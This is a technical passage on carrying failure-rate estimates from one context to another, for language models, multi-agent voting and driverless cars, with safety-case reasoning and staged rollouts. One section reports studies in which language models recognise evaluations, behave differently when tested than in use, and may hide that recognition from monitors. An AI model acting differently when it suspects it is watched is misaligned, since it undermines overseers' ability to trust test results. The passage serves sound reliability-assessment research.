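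This interval is less cautious than a bound from conservative Bayesian inference because it covers only priors of one mathematical form. The experiments also sampled 160 combinations per domain, so the true extremes may lie outside the interval. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also suggest using the lowest median as a worst-case estimate, but under the prior that produced that median, the true success rate has an even chance of being lower.

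### One model, two reading tests

They tried the method on four models and four public benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test reading: BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. If w is the share of RACE-H tasks in the profile, GPT-4o's overall success rate is

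0.909(1−w) + 0.552w = 0.909 − 0.357w.

The table applies this to the three mixes in the experiment, using the raw scores in place of the full Bayesian estimates.

| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o, ten tasks in a row without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 26% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% | 4% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% | 0.5% |

The two models fail almost equally often when most tasks come from BoolQ, but GPT-4o fails more than two and a half times as often as the other model when most come from RACE-H. The middle row is no more likely than the others to show the model's real success rate, because its 51.7% share reflects only how many questions the two benchmarks contain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say such proxies are unsuitable for real deployments.

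The score of 55.2% is questionable. Elsewhere the paper reports an overall success rate of 80% or more for every model, with GPT-4o close behind Sonnet, but GPT-4o's four scores average 68% under the stated weights. The arithmetic works the same way for any two scores this far apart.

An assessor with limited time should spend more of it on the profile than on the prior. In a simulation with 1,900 tasks and a known success rate of 58.6%, changing the prior moved the median estimate by less than one percentage point. For GPT-4o, a ten-point error in the share of RACE-H tasks moves the result by 3.6 points. (None of the simulation's three ranges of medians contained the true rate, though the wider 90% intervals all did.)

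HIP-LLM handles a move from A to B in the same way as the accident model of Popov, who also co-authored HIP-LLM. It takes the success rates from tests in A and the profile from B. But a benchmark's questions may be easier or harder than B's tasks of the same name, in which case the success rates would not carry over.

### Reliability for a particular user

In his November 2026 paper, Zhao argues that an assessor should state a language model's reliability for a specified group of users. Users of the same model differ in which tasks they bring, how they word them and what they count as a failure. Zhao offers a research agenda and has not yet tested the whole method.

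How a request is written matters more for a language model than for ordinary software. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts for LLaMA-2-13B, but not their meaning, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The tasks were the same each time, so none of the difference came from the mix of tasks. Zhao notes that the experiment doesn't show how often users choose the bad formats, which the assessor has to know to calculate a failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests in one format and 50% in another. If 90% of users in A choose the better format, the failure rate there is 14%. If users in B split evenly between the two formats, the rate is 30%, even though users in A and B ask for the same things.

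A test that draws real requests from A's users already includes the different ways they word them, and Zhao warns against counting that variation again as a separate risk. The record still contains no information about how B's users word their requests. Generating paraphrases does not by itself provide that information, because the assessor also has to show that people use them and that each preserves the meaning of the original request.

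In the driving examples, a fatal crash is a failure in every city, but users of a language model have different needs, and one may accept a refusal to answer that another would count as a failure. The assessor then has to rescore A's record by B's standard before reusing it, which requires the original answers and not just a count of failures. People may also miss errors. Zhao describes a study in which Zhou and colleagues found that instruction-trained models were more often correct than earlier ones, but avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of those errors, so the recorded failure rate would have been too low.

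Many benchmarks collect difficult tasks to expose weaknesses, but a long list of weaknesses does not show how often users will meet them. Zhao recalls a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten over the same 50 years.

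Zhao's example of a proper claim concerns a model that answers billing questions. Each whole conversation counts as one demand, and a serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false report that the problem is solved. The operator accepts the model only if the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is below 2.5% of conversations. The illustrative estimate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the operator does not accept the model.

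By the failure-free rule, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough for that claim. If 1.8% of conversations fail, the operator needs about 1,400 conversations. Both figures assume that conversations are independent, but one billing error might bring in dozens of customers with the same question. If the 1,400 came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as about 740 independent conversations.

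The claim also applies only to one version of the service. Besides the model's weights, a version includes the instructions the operator gives the model, the documents it retrieves, and the filters and routing around it. Any of these can change without the user noticing, so an operator can move from context A to context B without any new users. Zhao cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

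### Several models in one workflow

Developers often divide a task among several language models, or agents, that pass results to one another or vote on an answer. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend HIP-LLM to such systems. They estimate each agent's failure rate for each type of demand, combine the agents according to how the system works, and weight the results by the profile. For three agents and a majority vote, the failure rate on one type of demand is

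θ_V + (1−θ_V)Φ,

where Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail and θ_V is the probability that the program that counts the votes fails. More agents cannot bring the total below θ_V. Counting any two failures as a failed vote is slightly pessimistic, because two agents may make different mistakes that the vote corrects.

The test used a system that looks up chemicals on the European Chemicals Agency's website and reports their official hazard statements. Three models each read saved pages for nine substances, ten times per substance. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the statements on the official record. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons and were left out. The last column assumes that 20% of demands concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% concern substances with more than one.

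| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, two or more | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting did much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best. If GPT-5-mini never fails, the vote fails when the other two models fail together. For substances with several statements, that would happen on 10.1% × 42.9%, or 4.3%, of demands if their failures were independent. A developer would then do better to use GPT-5-mini alone. If the vote-counter itself failed on 5% of demands, voting would be hardly better than using Gemini alone.

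Nine substances are too few to settle the comparison. The estimates treat ten readings of one page as ten independent demands, but failures clustered heavily, and all of Gemini's came from a single substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of readings, the interval for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–33.5%, and the interval for the vote widened to 4.8–40.7%.

Tunctürk and colleagues chose the 20/80 mix and did not measure it. Letting the share of single-statement substances range from 5% to 35% widens the calculated interval for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so in this case the uncertainty about the agents matters more than the uncertainty about the mix. The mix would be hard to measure, because an operator can't sort incoming requests by the number of hazard statements before knowing the answers. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by something visible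 in advance, such as the size of the molecule. The operator would then have to show that it predicts failure equally well in A and B.

The only failed vote occurred after a call to Gemini failed, a situation that the calculation left out. The two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement. When Gemini is unavailable, any omission by Qwen makes the vote fail. If Gemini were unavailable for one demand in ten, the calculated failure rate for substances with several statements would rise from 4.3% to 8.2%. The same models, given the same mix of chemicals, could therefore be much less reliable in a place with a poorer connection.

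### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model handles a demand the same way in a test (A) as in ordinary use (B). If the model can tell the two apart, its failure rate may differ between them even when the task is identical.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI measured such a difference in a study published on 3 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Because the researchers matched the situations, though only approximately, most of the gap should come from different failure rates within each type of demand rather than from a different mix of types.

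The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Success also seemed to depend on what the model thought the test was about. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input.

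To see how recognition affects a transferred rate, let r be the share of demands of one type on which the model suspects a test. Let u be its failure rate on those demands and v its failure rate on the rest. If u and v are the same in both contexts, then

q_B − q_A = (r_B − r_A)(u − v).

Recognition biases the forecast only if the model suspects a test more often in one context than in the other and behaves differently when it does. In the OpenAI study, the recognition rate r differed between contexts by at most 79 points, so recognition alone could explain the largest gap only if suspicion lowered that model's success rate by at least 47 points. That is more than the difference in success rate between right and wrong guesses about the test's purpose, so imperfect matching may account for part of the gap.

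A model's suspicion that it is being tested may partly carry over into ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a request looks like a test because of what it asks, it will also look like one when a real user makes it, so the test remains a fair guide to ordinary use. Suspicion caused by a clumsy imitation of a company's file system does not carry over, because the imitation exists only in the test. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers collected real tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

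A clean test record also proves less if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 4,600 tests of one type without a failure, enough for 99% confidence in a failure rate below 0.1%. If it suspected a test in 83.7% of them, the highest share in OpenAI's study, only about 750 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the failure-free rule, those 750 support a limit of 0.6% at the same confidence. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, this six times weaker limit applies. The scale factor is the same as for a car that met too little rain, with demands that raise no suspicion in place of wet ones.

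Even 750 may be too many, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may notice evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe. The assessor would then be sorting demands by whether the model recognised a test, which the available methods only partly detect.

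The direction of the error is also uncertain. In OpenAI's study, models failed more often in the test than in use, so the test's failure rate would have overestimated failures in use. A different test could underestimate them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models' recognition that they are being tested can cause errors in either direction. The study covered only six models and one kind of warning, so it can't establish that failure rates are generally no higher in use than in testing. However, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in use, so test results may rank models correctly even if they give the wrong failure rate for each.

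The strangest worst-case prior from conservative Bayesian inference, under which a car is excellent in City A but misses the bound in City B, is also more plausible for a model that can recognise tests. Such a model could behave well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, and more tests of the same kind would not count against this possibility. The assessor has to keep it in the doubt, 1−φ, unless other evidence excludes it, such as a comparison of matched cases in testing and use.

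More realistic tests would reduce r_A. OpenAI restarts models from the middle of real, anonymised conversations and uses another language model to imitate the replies of software tools. It finds that inconsistencies in the imitation can still reveal the test, and that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Records of actual use avoid this problem, but monitoring software may miss failures, and this risk seems to be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports evidence from pre-release tests that models are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible. OpenAI's internal records also reflect the work of its own researchers, whose tasks differ from those of most users.

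## From an uncertain component rate to a claim about system safety

A failure rate that an assessor carries from City A to City B is often for a single component, such as the software that detects pedestrians. A regulator wants a claim about accidents, which also depend on what the rest of the car does when that component fails. The assessor must therefore combine several uncertain rates, and multiplying the best estimates can give a figure that is too low.

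### A detector and its backup monitor

Suppose a simple monitor brakes if the detector misses a pedestrian, so the car hits someone only if both fail. Let X be the probability that the detector misses on a given demand, and Y the probability that the monitor fails when the detector has missed. The accident probability per demand is then XY. In City A, the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor fails on one miss in 1,000, so XY is 10^-7. City B's regulator requires at most 10^-6.

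Rain and darkness make both components less reliable, so the assessor multiplies both rates by the same environment factor f. As with the controller earlier, f is lognormal with a median of 2 and a log standard deviation σ of 0.7, which gives it a mean of 2.56. Multiplying the two expected rates gives 2.56² × 10^-7, or 6.5 × 10^-7, which meets the requirement. But if f is high, both rates are high together, and the correct expected value is

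E[XY] = E[f²] × 10^-7 = 10.7 × 10^-7,

which does not meet it. For a lognormal factor, E[f²] exceeds E[f]² by a factor of e^(σ²), here 1.63, so the usual multiplication understates the risk by 39%.

| | Separate factors for X and Y | One shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accident probability | 6.5 × 10^-7 | 10.7 × 10^-7 |
| 95% upper limit | 2.0 × 10^-6 | 4.0 × 10^-6 |
| Confidence in a bound of 10^-6 | 82% | 74% |

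The error grows with the number of protective layers. With a third layer exposed to the same factor, the expected probability would be 4.3 times the product of the three expected rates. If either failure alone caused an accident, the rates would roughly add instead of multiplying, and the expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its parts are related. A shared factor therefore distorts estimates most for redundant designs, which engineers rely on to reach very low rates.

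The formula treats the rates in A as exact. When they are uncertain too, simulation is usually easier. Suppose the evidence from A gives a posterior of Gamma(20, 200,000) for the detector and Beta(2, 1998) for the monitor. Each run of the simulation draws a value for f and one for each rate in A, multiplies both rates by the same f, and multiplies the results together. After 100,000 runs, the average product estimates the expected accident probability to within about 2%, and the value that 5% of the products exceed is the 95% upper limit. The mean is still 10.7 × 10^-7 and the upper limit still about 4 × 10^-6, so, as with the controller, more testing in A would hardly help.

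The same effect arises without any change of context if the failure rates of two components come from the same data. If both rates have the controller's earlier distribution, Gamma(5.5, 100,000), then E[X²] is 18% higher than E[X]². If the estimate rests on only half a failure's worth of evidence, E[X²] is three times E[X]². Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the US nuclear regulator's advice on handling uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs).

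A shared factor is the cautious assumption only until there is evidence from B. Suppose the detector handles 20,000 demands in B without a miss, when two misses would be expected at A's rate. This suggests that f is low. If the monitor has the same f, its estimated rate also falls, although nobody has observed the monitor in B, and the expected accident probability drops to 1.1 × 10^-7. With separate factors, it drops only to 2.4 × 10^-7. An assessor who assumed a shared factor out of caution would now have the more optimistic figure, and would need to show that rain and darkness affect both components alike.

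### Failures on the same demands

The calculation also depends on measuring the monitor's failure rate on the pedestrians the detector misses. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see. The detector misses 0.9% of them and 0.001% of the others, or about one in 10,000 overall. The monitor fails on 5% of the hard cases and 0.05% of the others, or about one in 1,000 overall. Multiplying the overall rates, even if both are known exactly, gives an accident probability of 10^-7. The true probability is 4.5 × 10^-6, which is 45 times higher, because about 90% of the detector's misses are hard cases for the monitor too.

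The monitor's failure rate therefore has to be estimated from demands that the detector missed. If the detector misses one demand in 10,000, collecting the 3,000 misses needed to support a monitor failure rate of 10^-3 at 95% confidence would take 30 million demands. The rate may also change without any change to the monitor. Zhao and colleagues point out that a safety subsystem's chance of success depends on the mix of situations created by the main system's failures, and that this mix shifts as the main system learns. For example, a retrained detector might miss fewer pedestrians but leave the monitor with only the hardest ones to detect.

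If the assessor knows nothing about how the failures are related, the probability of both occurring could be anything from zero to the smaller of the two rates. The worst case in City A is then 10^-4, the same as if there were no monitor. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes a method for calculating with such intervals and applies it to a pressure tank. Earlier analysts of the tank had assumed that its components were independent and their rates exactly known, and later work found that these assumptions underestimated the probability of failure.

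### Which number a decision needs

We can use a distribution for the accident rate to answer several questions, and the answers may support different conclusions. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of a failure rate of 10^-6 and a 1% chance of a rate of 10^-2.

- The confidence that its rate is below 10^-5 is 99%.
- Its expected rate is about 10^-4, nearly all of it from the 1% chance.
- Its chance of surviving 10,000 demands is 98%.

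A standard that sets a limit on the failure rate calls for the first figure. An insurer or a regulator adding up expected deaths needs the expected rate. An operator deciding whether to run a few cars for six months may care most about the chance of having no accident in that time.

The true chance of surviving 10,000 demands is 98%, because the failures are concentrated in the unlikely bad case. Substituting the expected failure rate, which is slightly above 10^-4, for X in (1 − X)^10,000 gives only 36%. In their 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues call it incorrect to convert a conservative expected rate into a chance of survival in this way. The conversion errs towards caution, because the average of (1 − X)^m is never lower than (1 − E[X])^m.

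Zhao and colleagues stress that no prior is the worst for every purpose, and that using a worst-case prior chosen for a different question makes the result too optimistic. In their road-death example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car's pfm is at most the goal of 1.09 × 10^-10. Suppose the car has driven 10 million miles without a death. All three worst-case priors put the favourable 90% of the probability at exactly that goal, but they differ in where they put the remaining 10%.

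| Where the prior puts the other 10% | Confidence that the car matches human drivers | Expected pfm | Chance of no death in the next 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1.09 × 10^-8 (worst for confidence) | **90.9%** | 1.1 × 10^-9 | 93.0% |
| 2.5 × 10^-8 (worst for survival) | 92.0% | 2.1 × 10^-9 | **91.7%** |
| 1.04 × 10^-7 (worst for expected pfm) | 96.2% | **4.0 × 10^-9** | 95.2% |

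The figures in bold are the worst cases. As before, confidence in the bound is lowest when the unsafe car's rate is just above the bound. The expected rate is highest when the unsafe car is much more dangerous, even though such a car is less likely to have survived so far. An assessor who used the prior in the last row to calculate confidence would report 96.2% and accept a 95% claim that needs 69 million miles. An assessor who used the prior that minimises confidence to calculate the expected pfm would understate it almost fourfold.

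### When demands are not independent

All these figures assume that each demand is a separate test of the system. A car that fails in fog may fail repeatedly until the fog lifts, and software whose internal state has become corrupted may go on failing until someone restarts it. To represent such clustering, Salako and Zhao use a model published by Klotz in 1973. It has two unknowns: the failure rate x, and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n demands without a failure is

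(1−x) × [1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x)]^(n−1).

This expression equals the ordinary (1−x)^n when λ = x. For small x, it is close to e^(−n(1−λ)x), so clustering reduces the effective number of tests by a factor of 1−λ. With λ = 0.9, 4,600 failure-free demands provide about as much evidence as 460 independent ones. In the extreme case, λ = 1, the system either succeeds on every demand or fails on every demand. A system with a failure rate of 10^-4 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so a longer test adds no information.

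An assessor who can't rule out such a case has to include it in the prior. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who give positive dependence a 5% probability. As successes accumulate, these assessors' worst-case confidence in a bound of 10^-4 at first rises almost as it would with independent demands, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because eventually the only system likely to produce such a long clean record is one whose demands all succeed or fail together. Any nonzero probability of positive dependence eventually has this effect. Doubt about negative dependence, where failures tend to alternate with successes, makes almost no difference.

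The effect can appear after a realistic number of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers 100,000 failure-free tests of a system whose engineering goal is a failure rate of 10^-5. Assuming independence, the worst-case 99% upper bound is 4.7 × 10^-5. If the assessor gives positive dependence a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 0.1. A system that just meets its goal has a 37% chance of passing all 100,000 tests, whereas one with completely dependent demands is almost certain to pass. The probability of dependence therefore rises from 0.35% to more than 1%, which is enough to defeat a claim at 99% confidence.

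Confidence doesn't collapse if the software might have no faults, because fault-free software can also produce an endless clean record. If θ is the probability that it is fault-free, ψ the probability of positive dependence and p the required bound, the worst-case confidence tends to

θ / [θ + (1−p)ψ].

With a 70% chance of fault-free software and a 5% chance of positive dependence, the limit is 93%. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce the chance of dependence to below 3.7%.

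A few failures can also help. In a driverless-car example, Salako and Zhao found that worst-case confidence could eventually approach certainty if some failures had occurred, but not if none had. A record with both successes and failures rules out a system whose demands all have the same outcome. The car still has to drive much further to make up for each failure, especially if failures occur in succession.

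These are worst cases, and an assessor can often find evidence against them. If testers choose each demand separately and reset the software between demands, one failure is unlikely to cause another. They also need to check that some demands were difficult and that all failures were logged, since a problem with either would produce the same long run of apparent successes. Miles driven in City A are less independent than separately chosen tests, because consecutive miles share the same weather, traffic and software state.

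### Records that leave out the type of failure

The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger (a false positive) or by not braking when there is (a false negative), but a log may record only that it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that an assessor who has only the total number of failures can get a result that is too optimistic, even when using the worst-case prior for the overall failure rate.

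They consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to brake or carry on. The assessor is 90% confident that its total failure rate is at most 1.09 × 10^-10 per decision, and certain that neither type of failure has a rate below 10^-15. Without failures, the missing labels make no difference. But if the monitor makes about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions, just enough for 95% confidence in some bound, and then fails once, how many more correct decisions does it need to regain that confidence?

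It needs about 10^10 if the log doesn't record the type of failure, and about 10^13 if it does. If the assessor has a lower limit only for the total failure rate, and not for each type, a failure of known type reduces the confidence to zero, and no amount of further success restores it.

The extra detail has such a large effect because it permits a more pessimistic explanation of the failure. The bound in this example is about 1.1 × 10^-10, only slightly above the goal. In the coarse record, a monitor that just meets its goal is almost as likely to fail as one that just misses the bound, so the failure reduces the odds in favour of the good monitor by less than 1%. If the log also records that the failure was a false positive, the two monitors could differ much more. Almost all of the good monitor's failures might be false negatives, with a false-positive rate of 10^-15, while most of the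 bad monitor's failures might be false positives. The bad monitor would then be about 110,000 times as likely as the good one to produce the observed failure.

Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the worst case only for the record and statistical model the assessor puts into it. If the record doesn't show which failures were false positives and which were false negatives, Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend calculating the worst case for every possible breakdown and reporting the lowest confidence. With two unlabelled failures, the assessor would try two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each. This is safe but may be useless, because the reported confidence will be zero unless there is evidence for a lower limit on each type of failure.

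Recording the type is often better, although it takes work. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the log does not show whether a collision would otherwise have happened. Analysts have to use the data from before the braking to simulate what the car would have done, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad cite an American trial of vehicle safety warnings that recorded video along with sensor data ten times a second. Analysts later used these recordings to sort the alerts into valid, false and missed.

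Another reason an assessor needs to know the error types for the detector and monitor is that the formula XY covers only accidents that false negatives allow. It leaves out accidents that false positives can cause, such as when a car brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it.

### How the pieces fit into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated context. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, covering autonomous systems with machine-learning components. Claims state properties of the system, evidence supports the lowest-level claims, and arguments explain why the evidence or lower-level claims justify the claim above them. A side claim justifies each of these steps.

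The templates also include defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recorded failure that breaks the limit. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a log that may not include every failure. The table applies this structure to the car with the detector and monitor.

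| Part of the case | Content | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The expected accident probability in City B is at most 10^-6 per demand | The decision depends on the chance of an accident-free first year instead |
| Evidence from A | Posterior distributions for the detector's and monitor's failure rates | Engineers staged the misses used to test the monitor, and real ones are harder |
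| Argument linking A and B | Both rates change by the same factor, probably between 0.5 and 8 | City B has a type of demand that City A lacked |
| Evidence from B | Demands handled so far and any failures | Failures cluster, or the log misses some |
| System model | An accident happens only if both components fail | Unnecessary braking causes accidents too |

The argument linking A and B can instead rest on a belief, held with probability φ, that failure rates are no worse in City B than in City A, or on reweighting the failure rates to match City B's operational profile. Whichever method the assessor chooses, the case should include its assumptions as side claims with their own evidence, because the calculation is valid only if they hold.

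Some defeaters lead to more testing or a change in the model, and the rest remain as doubts. In the templates, an assessor starts with a claim and a level of confidence, such as 95% from a statistical test, and adjusts that confidence for doubts the test did not cover. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how to calculate this adjustment as very much a research topic, and expect many assessors to judge qualitatively whether the remaining doubts matter.

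### The probability that the argument is wrong

A simple bound puts a number on this doubt. Suppose the argument concludes that the accident probability per demand is at most q_L, and has probability d of being wrong. If it is wrong, the accident probability is at most q_H. The expected accident probability is then no higher than

(1−d) q_L + d q_H.

In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use this bound to describe the risk of a newly approved system. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where careful safety assessments proved badly wrong.

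For the claim of 10^-6, let d be 1%. If nothing limits the accident probability when the argument is wrong, q_H is 1 and the bound is 0.01, ten thousand times the claimed value. Even if the assessor can show that the accident probability could never exceed 10^-3, the bound is 1.1 × 10^-5, eleven times the claim. With d at 1% and q_H at 10^-3, making the claim a thousand times stricter, so that q_L is 10^-9, reduces the bound by only 9%, to 10^-5.

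To bring the bound down to 2 × 10^-6, the assessor has to reduce d q_H to about 10^-6. The probability that the argument is wrong can then be at most one in a thousand if q_H is 10^-3, or one in a million if q_H is 1, which nobody could justify for an argument about a car in a new city. In a similar result from the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues, an expert has to be 99.91% confident in a claim of 10^-4 to use 10^-3 as a safe expected failure probability.

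Limiting the damage when an argument fails is often easier than making the argument more certain. Suppose the only possible mistake in the car's safety case is that the monitor does not work at all in City B. The detector alone has an expected failure rate of 2.6 × 10^-4 there. With a 1% probability of this mistake and the earlier estimate of 1.07 × 10^-6 for the working system, the expected accident probability is 3.6 × 10^-6. This is still too high, but far below 0.01.

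Bishop and colleagues recommend several fallback claims for the same reason. If q_H is 10^-2, a claim of 10^-6 with 1% doubt gives a bound of 1.0 × 10^-4. If a separate argument gives 95% confidence that the accident probability is at most 10^-4 even when the main claim is false, the bound falls to 6.9 × 10^-6. The second argument has to rest on different evidence, since a mistake that invalidates both would leave the assessor with only q_H.

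The doubt d and the 1−φ of a no-worse belief can overlap. If the assessor has allowed a 10% chance that City B is worse, that 10% already includes the possibility of heavier rain, and counting the rain again in d would be needlessly pessimistic. The doubt d should cover anything the model leaves out, such as a mistake in the failure log, an untested type of demand or the wrong formula for the system. The assessor therefore needs a written list of what each number covers.

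Accident-free operation reduces the bound quickly, because a system as bad as the worst case would soon have an accident. As successes accumulate, the assumed q_H must fall to whatever rate now gives the highest expected accident probability. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor with 80% confidence in a claim of 10^-5 needs 1,000 accident-free demands before the bound falls to 10^-4. For a claim of 10^-6 with 1% doubt, the bound falls from 0.01 to 4.7 × 10^-6 after 1,000 such demands, and to about 2 × 10^-6 after 3,700.

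The usual conditions for a failure-free record apply. If the doubt is about the argument that connects the two cities, the demands must also occur in City B.

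## Entering the new context in stages

An operator has to drive the first miles in City B without any record there. It can limit the harm from a wrongly transferred failure rate by starting with a few cars and adding more as the accident-free record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a fleet can grow this way at a chosen level of risk.

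### How far a record supports the next stage

The calculation starts from the probability P that the car has no faults that could cause an accident in City B. If it does have such faults, its accident rate could be anything. Suppose the fleet has driven for T car-months without an accident and the next stage will be k times as long. Let u be the probability that a faulty car would have got through the first T car-months. It would get through both periods with probability u^(1+k), so by Bayes' theorem the probability of an accident in the next stage is

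(1−P)(u − u^(1+k)) / [P + (1−P)u].

The assessor doesn't know u, so they use the value that makes this probability highest. A very dangerous car would probably have had an accident already, and a nearly safe one would probably get through the next stage too, so the worst case lies in between. With P = 0.8 and k = 3, the worst case is a car that has an accident about once every 2T car-months. The probability of an accident in the next stage is therefore at most about 10%, whether the record so far is one car-month or a thousand.

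| Next stage, as a multiple of the record | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

One of their examples is a test fleet whose cars each drive 10,000 km a month. From simulations, track tests and checks on the safety monitors, the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 10^-8 per km, which is near the average rate of fatal accidents for human drivers. Over 100 car-months, or a million km, a rate that low adds only about one percentage point to the risk of an accident, so in the early stages the assessor can treat the car as fault-free with probability 0.8.

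After one accident-free month with one car, the operator can run three cars for a month at a risk of about 10%. The record is then four car-months, which allows up to twelve more, and the operator runs nine cars for the third month. This brings the record to 13 car-months, which allows another 39, so the nine cars can continue for 4.3 months.

For a car arriving from City A, the 80% has to come from the old record and the argument for transferring it. An assessor with 95% confidence in City A, and an 85% belief that City B is no worse whatever the true rate in City A, would start with 81%. That figure already uses the miles from City A, so including them in T would count them twice.

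A growing fleet uses up its allowance of further driving faster. If the operator adds cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and a record of t months supports only (√(k+1) − 1)t more months. With k = 3, a year without accidents supports one more year, compared with three for a fixed fleet. Bishop and colleagues also consider five vehicles that run for two years on an enclosed industrial site without an accident, with P = 0.92 and k = 5. Their 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, which would last ten years at the same fleet size but only about ten months if the operator adds ten vehicles a month. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the supported period above 15 months.

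Real services have grown at very different rates. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars drove 0.14 million driverless miles in 2023 and 5.03 million in 2024, 36 times as many. An assessor who wanted 90% confidence for all of 2024 from a single review at the start of the year would have needed a P of 0.89, so the local record would have added almost nothing. Monthly reviews would have given the local record more weight. In Atlanta, total mileage rose 60%, from 5.4 million in Waymo's figures for March 2026 to 8.6 million in June. For that increase, a P of 0.56 is enough.

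Starting with a small fleet limits how many more accidents happen before the operator can react to the first, though it does not make a faulty car any less likely to have that first accident. Suppose the car averages one accident every 20 car-months in City B, and the operator needs a month to establish the cause and withdraw the fleet. In that month, nine cars would have an average of 0.45 further accidents, and a hundred cars would have five. At the same accident rate, there is also a 52% chance that the three test months would pass without any accident.

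### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*. He argued that using accident-free testing to justify further testing exposes road users to undue risk, and so does claiming that the system is "probably perfect". He sees the same problem in phased releases of software updates, and proposes basing expansion on the safety case instead of on miles driven.

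Before the test fleet's first month there is no record, so the worst-case chance of an accident is the full 20% that the assessor could not rule out. Pedestrians and other drivers bear that risk. If the evidence justified only 50% confidence in the car instead of 80%, the worst-case risk in a stage three times as long as the record would be 30% instead of 10%, and a few months without an accident would not reveal the mistake.

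Bishop and colleagues can reply that their method needs more than miles. If P is zero, the guaranteed chance of survival is zero however long the record. P has to come from design, verification and testing, the contents of a safety case. Bishop and colleagues also expect the operator to continue that work during deployment. Otherwise the accident rate assumed at the start, here 10^-8 per km, would limit what the operator could claim, even as the accident-free record grew. In a 2023 talk, they also called for strict monitoring and control of risk across the fleet, in case the safety argument is wrong.

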